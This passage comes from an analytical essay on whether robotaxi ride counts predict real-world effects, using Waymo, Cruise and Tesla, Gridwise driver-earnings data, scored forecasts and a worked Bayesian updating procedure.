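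Their argument also suggests a rival indicator, the reliability of AI agents. A paper they coauthored, described by Berkman Klein Center (2026), recommends measuring reliability separately from accuracy. If poor reliability delays deployment, a good measure of reliability should improve before the count rises.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks can miss real-world usefulness and that safety-critical fields adopt technology slowly. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate how far AI could change human life. Slow adoption now can't settle this dispute, because the disagreement is about how large the effects will eventually be.

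### The case that volume misses the main event

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes AI systems speeding up AI research inside the company that built them. If the important work happens there, public counts of taxi rides and warehouse picks leave it out. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their estimated rate of unaided success on two-to-four-hour research tasks, while Waymo's published figure stayed at half a million rides a week.

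Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI that improves its own design still can't remove external obstacles, such as slow institutions and the need for real-world trials. They cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as evidence that capability is easier to foresee than its effects. The essay forecast the technology very accurately but was mostly wrong about the direction of social change, as Kokotajlo conceded.

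This disagreement is partly testable. If progress inside the labs can overcome the outside obstacles, public deployment should accelerate in many industries at once, some time after internal success rates rise. So far, companies have published only a few months of internal figures, and they choose what to publish.

### Cruise: a rising count before a collapse

Cruise took about 15 months to drive its first million driverless miles, finishing in February 2023. In August, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. By that autumn, it had passed five million miles.

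On October 2, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. Brooks records that GM disbanded the business in December 2024.

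Anyone relying on cumulative mileage would have been most confident just before the suspension, because the total only goes up. Other public evidence had already given reason for concern. San Francisco's fire department had logged dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its crews' way. In August, two months before the suspension, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the regulator had Cruise cut its active fleet by half.

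The staffing figures came too late to help. In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and the company gave a ratio of one remote agent to every 15 to 20 cars. The two figures fit together:

1 agent ÷ 20 cars = 5% of an agent's time per car
1 agent ÷ 15 cars = 6.7% of an agent's time per car

At those ratios, agents would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time. Waymo had about 43 cars per agent in 2026, though the two companies may define an agent differently. If Cruise had published its ratio in the spring, observers would have known how much the service relied on people, but they could not have learned from it how the company would deal with regulators after a crash.

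Whether Cruise's volume was a false signal depends on which outcome it is used to predict. It was a poor predictor of Cruise's survival, but a better predictor of whether San Francisco would have a lasting driverless taxi service, because Waymo stayed and grew.

### Phoenix: years of driverless rides and very few of them

Bloomberg News dates the start of Waymo's driverless rides in the Phoenix area to late 2018, but the public service that opened that December still had safety drivers. Shortly before the pandemic, Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10%, or between 50 and 200, had nobody at the wheel. It opened fully driverless rides to the general public in October 2020.

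In May 2023 the whole company was still giving only about 10,000 rides a week. A forecaster who waited for an impressive volume before paying attention would have been several years late in noticing that the cars could carry passengers without a driver. This favors Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

Suburban Phoenix has wide streets, little rain and light traffic, so Waymo's cars did not need the same abilities there in 2020 as they later needed in San Francisco. They may have become able to handle dense city streets only shortly before deployment volume rose. To measure the lag between ability and volume, an outsider would need to know when Waymo's software first became safe enough for San Francisco, and only Waymo has the test data.

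In Los Angeles, Waymo's fleet grew by about half before its operating domain expanded. Waymo had more than 600 cars in over 120 square miles there in October 2025 (KQED, 2025). By September 2026 it had more than 900 in about the same area. The state didn't approve a much larger territory until August 2026. But any company that fills one area before asking for more would show the same order, so this example provides little evidence about whether the count predicts anything Waymo doesn't control.

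### What happened to human drivers

Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, October 22, 2026). Drivers' work and earnings are a promising outcome to compare with ride growth because Gridwise gets its numbers from drivers, not from a robotaxi operator.

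Lower total pay can come about in several ways:

total pay = hours worked × trips per hour × pay per trip

If drivers work 10% fewer hours, complete 5% fewer trips an hour and earn 6% more per trip, their total pay falls by 9% (0.90 × 0.95 × 1.06 = 0.906). Of these three figures, only trips per hour directly measures whether customers have become harder to find. Drivers may work fewer hours because robotaxis have taken their customers or because the drivers have found better work.

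Gridwise reported in January that drivers in five robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024, a figure Quartz also reports. The decline was 2.6% nationally and nearly 10% in Los Angeles. Waymo's rides more than tripled over the same year, but an annual comparison can't show which change came first.

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* extends the data to the second quarter of 2026 and reports the fees that platforms such as Uber and Lyft keep. The fee rate fell by 17.6% in the five robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% nationwide. If robotaxis caused the fall, it should be largest in the cities where they had captured the most business. Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026) gives estimates of that business for three of the cities, from the data company YipitData.

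| City | Robotaxis' share of ride spending | Change in platform fee rate over two years |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 15% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | 15% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | 16% | −12.9% |
| Austin | No estimate | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | No estimate | −28.7% |

The three cities with almost the same share have very different results. San Francisco's human drivers even earned 16% more per quarter. Platforms there may have cut their fees to keep drivers, or the lowest-earning drivers may have left, which would raise the average. A forecaster could not have predicted from the robotaxi count alone whether drivers' pay would rise or fall.

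Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors. The drivers in its data may not be typical, and "the rest of the country" is a poor comparison for San Francisco. An earlier Gridwise report, described in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, covered only four of the cities and excluded Atlanta, so the averages in the two reports don't form a continuous series.

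Even a large deployment doesn't guarantee that anybody is measuring its effects. Waymo had driven 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta by the end of March 2026. The drivers' union there has complained of falling income, but Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that the union has anecdotes and screenshots, not combined data. A union representative told Axios that gas, insurance and maintenance costs could also be contributing to the fall.

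Waymo's launches in new cities will allow a better test because they happen at different times. A forecaster can record human drivers' trips per hour before each launch, predict how far they will fall once robotaxis reach a chosen share of rides, and compare the result with similar cities without robotaxis. If trips per hour fall after robotaxi volume rises in one city after another, a national recession or a jump in insurance prices becomes a much less likely explanation.

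### Forecasts and how they turned out

| Forecast | Made | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo: a million rides a week by the end of 2026 | December 2025, repeated in February 2026 | Very likely to miss; the last announced figure was just over half a million |
| Musk: unsupervised Tesla rides by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Missed by 22 days, and only a few cars at first |
| Musk: half the US population might have access to autonomous Tesla rides by the end of 2025 | July 2025 | Missed; Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still had monitors |
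| Brooks: restricted driverless taxis in 10 major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | January 2018 | Correct |
| Brooks: the same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | January 2018 | Open, and probably correct |
| Brooks: driverless taxis with free choice of pickup and drop-off in one major US city, no earlier than 2032 | January 2018 | Wrong if the wording is taken at face value |

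Waymo's target needed much faster growth than the company had been achieving. In February 2026 it was giving about 400,000 rides a week, with ten months to go. Two simple extrapolations from its record give much lower figures:

At 17,000 more weekly rides each month: 400,000 + 10 × 17,000 = 570,000
At a doubling time of 15 months: 400,000 × 2^(10/15) ≈ 635,000

Both fall within the range of 550,000 to 700,000 that FutureSearch estimates Waymo had reached by late November. FutureSearch's median forecast for the next announced figure is 650,000, and it gives a 10% chance that the figure will exceed 880,000.

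Fleet size would have been an even earlier warning that Waymo would miss its target of a million rides a week. At 19 rides per car per day, that target takes about 7,500 cars (1,000,000 ÷ 133), and Waymo had 4,488 in November. Brooks notes that in May 2025 the company had 1,500 Jaguars and was building 2,000 more. Those 3,500 cars could provide about 466,000 rides a week, so the target depended on new models that had yet to carry the public. Production plans were a leading indicator of the ride count here, as one would expect if the supply of cars limits rides. The target was already out of reach before the November freeway ban, so the ban didn't cause the miss.

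A public target may be meant to motivate staff and investors as well as to predict, so the miss is only weak evidence about Waymo's judgment. Musk has been more accurate about direction than about dates and scale. According to Brooks, Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, then in November said the fleet would only double, to about 60. Tesla did later run without monitors in several cities. Musk couldn't have based his 2025 forecasts on unsupervised volume, because Tesla's public service had none. He based them on capability, and deployment fell well short of them.

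Brooks has predicted the pace of deployment better than most of the industry. In 2017 he collected 20 forecasts by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He also leaves the text of his own predictions unchanged.

Critics can fairly complain that Brooks scores himself generously. He avoids counting his 2032 prediction as a miss by classing Waymo's San Francisco service as "hemming and hawing", a category he introduced only in 2025, seven years after making the prediction. His original comment defined the service as what Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis can do, and didn't mention remote staff. Brooks argues that everyone in 2018 understood "driverless" to exclude remote help. That may be true, but forecasters should state such conditions when they make a prediction.

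"No earlier than" forecasts are also easy to get right, since one that names a distant enough year will nearly always succeed. A fairer method asks for a probability p and scores it as

(p − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to an event that happened scores 0.81, while one who gave it 40% scores 0.36. Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell how confident he was about 2032.

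Another of Brooks's predictions may turn out to be wrong. In 2025 he predicted that only Waymo and Zoox would matter to the success of self-driving cars in the US, and in January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service. By October, Tesla's cars were driving more than half a million miles a week without monitors. The prediction runs through 2035, so it is too early to score.

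### A procedure for forecasters

1. Write down the outcome, its threshold, its date and who will measure it. Choose the lag before looking at the data.
2. Track rides in a fixed set of cities, rides per car, assistance per 1,000 miles and the outcome itself. Alongside them, track rivals that might move earlier, such as vehicle orders, regulators' approvals and measures of reliability.
3. Discount supply. Growth in rides that only matches growth in the fleet should move a forecast very little.
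4. Discount regulation by looking where a new rule doesn't apply. After a freeway ban, for example, compare cities that never had freeway service.
5. Before each announcement, estimate how likely every possible result would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. The ratio of those two probabilities determines how far to move.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, human drivers in Gridwise's five cities will complete at least 10% fewer trips an hour than in 2025, after subtracting the national change. The new evidence is that Waymo misses its target of a million rides.

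The forecaster first assumes a 60% chance of a miss if the hypothesis is true and an 85% chance if it is false. Both probabilities are high because companies often miss ambitious targets.

Prior odds: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429
Likelihood ratio: 0.60 ÷ 0.85 = 0.706
New odds: 0.429 × 0.706 = 0.303
New probability: 0.303 ÷ 1.303 ≈ 23%

Hitting the target would have raised the probability to 53%, a much larger move, because success would have been the greater surprise.

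The calculation still has to allow for supply. Waymo had about three-fifths of the cars it needed, and a shortage in 2026 would have caused a miss regardless of what happens to drivers by 2028. If the chance of a miss under the hypothesis was therefore 80%, the ratio is 0.94 and the probability falls only to 29%, so most of the drop calculated without the shortage disappears.

Starting from 29%, later evidence might move the estimate as follows. The ratios are judgments that another forecaster could reasonably change.

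| New evidence | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rides double because the fleet doubles | 1.2 | 33% |
| Rides per car rise by a third in the same cities, with no more assistance per mile | 2 | 45% |
| Human drivers' trips per hour fall after robotaxi volume rises in four of five new cities | 4 | 62% |
| Rides double, but human drivers' trips per hour keep pace with the national average | 0.5 | 17% |

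Each row is a separate case. A forecaster who sees two of them can multiply their ratios only if the second adds new information. A company announcement and a regulator's filing that describe the same rides should count as one piece of evidence.
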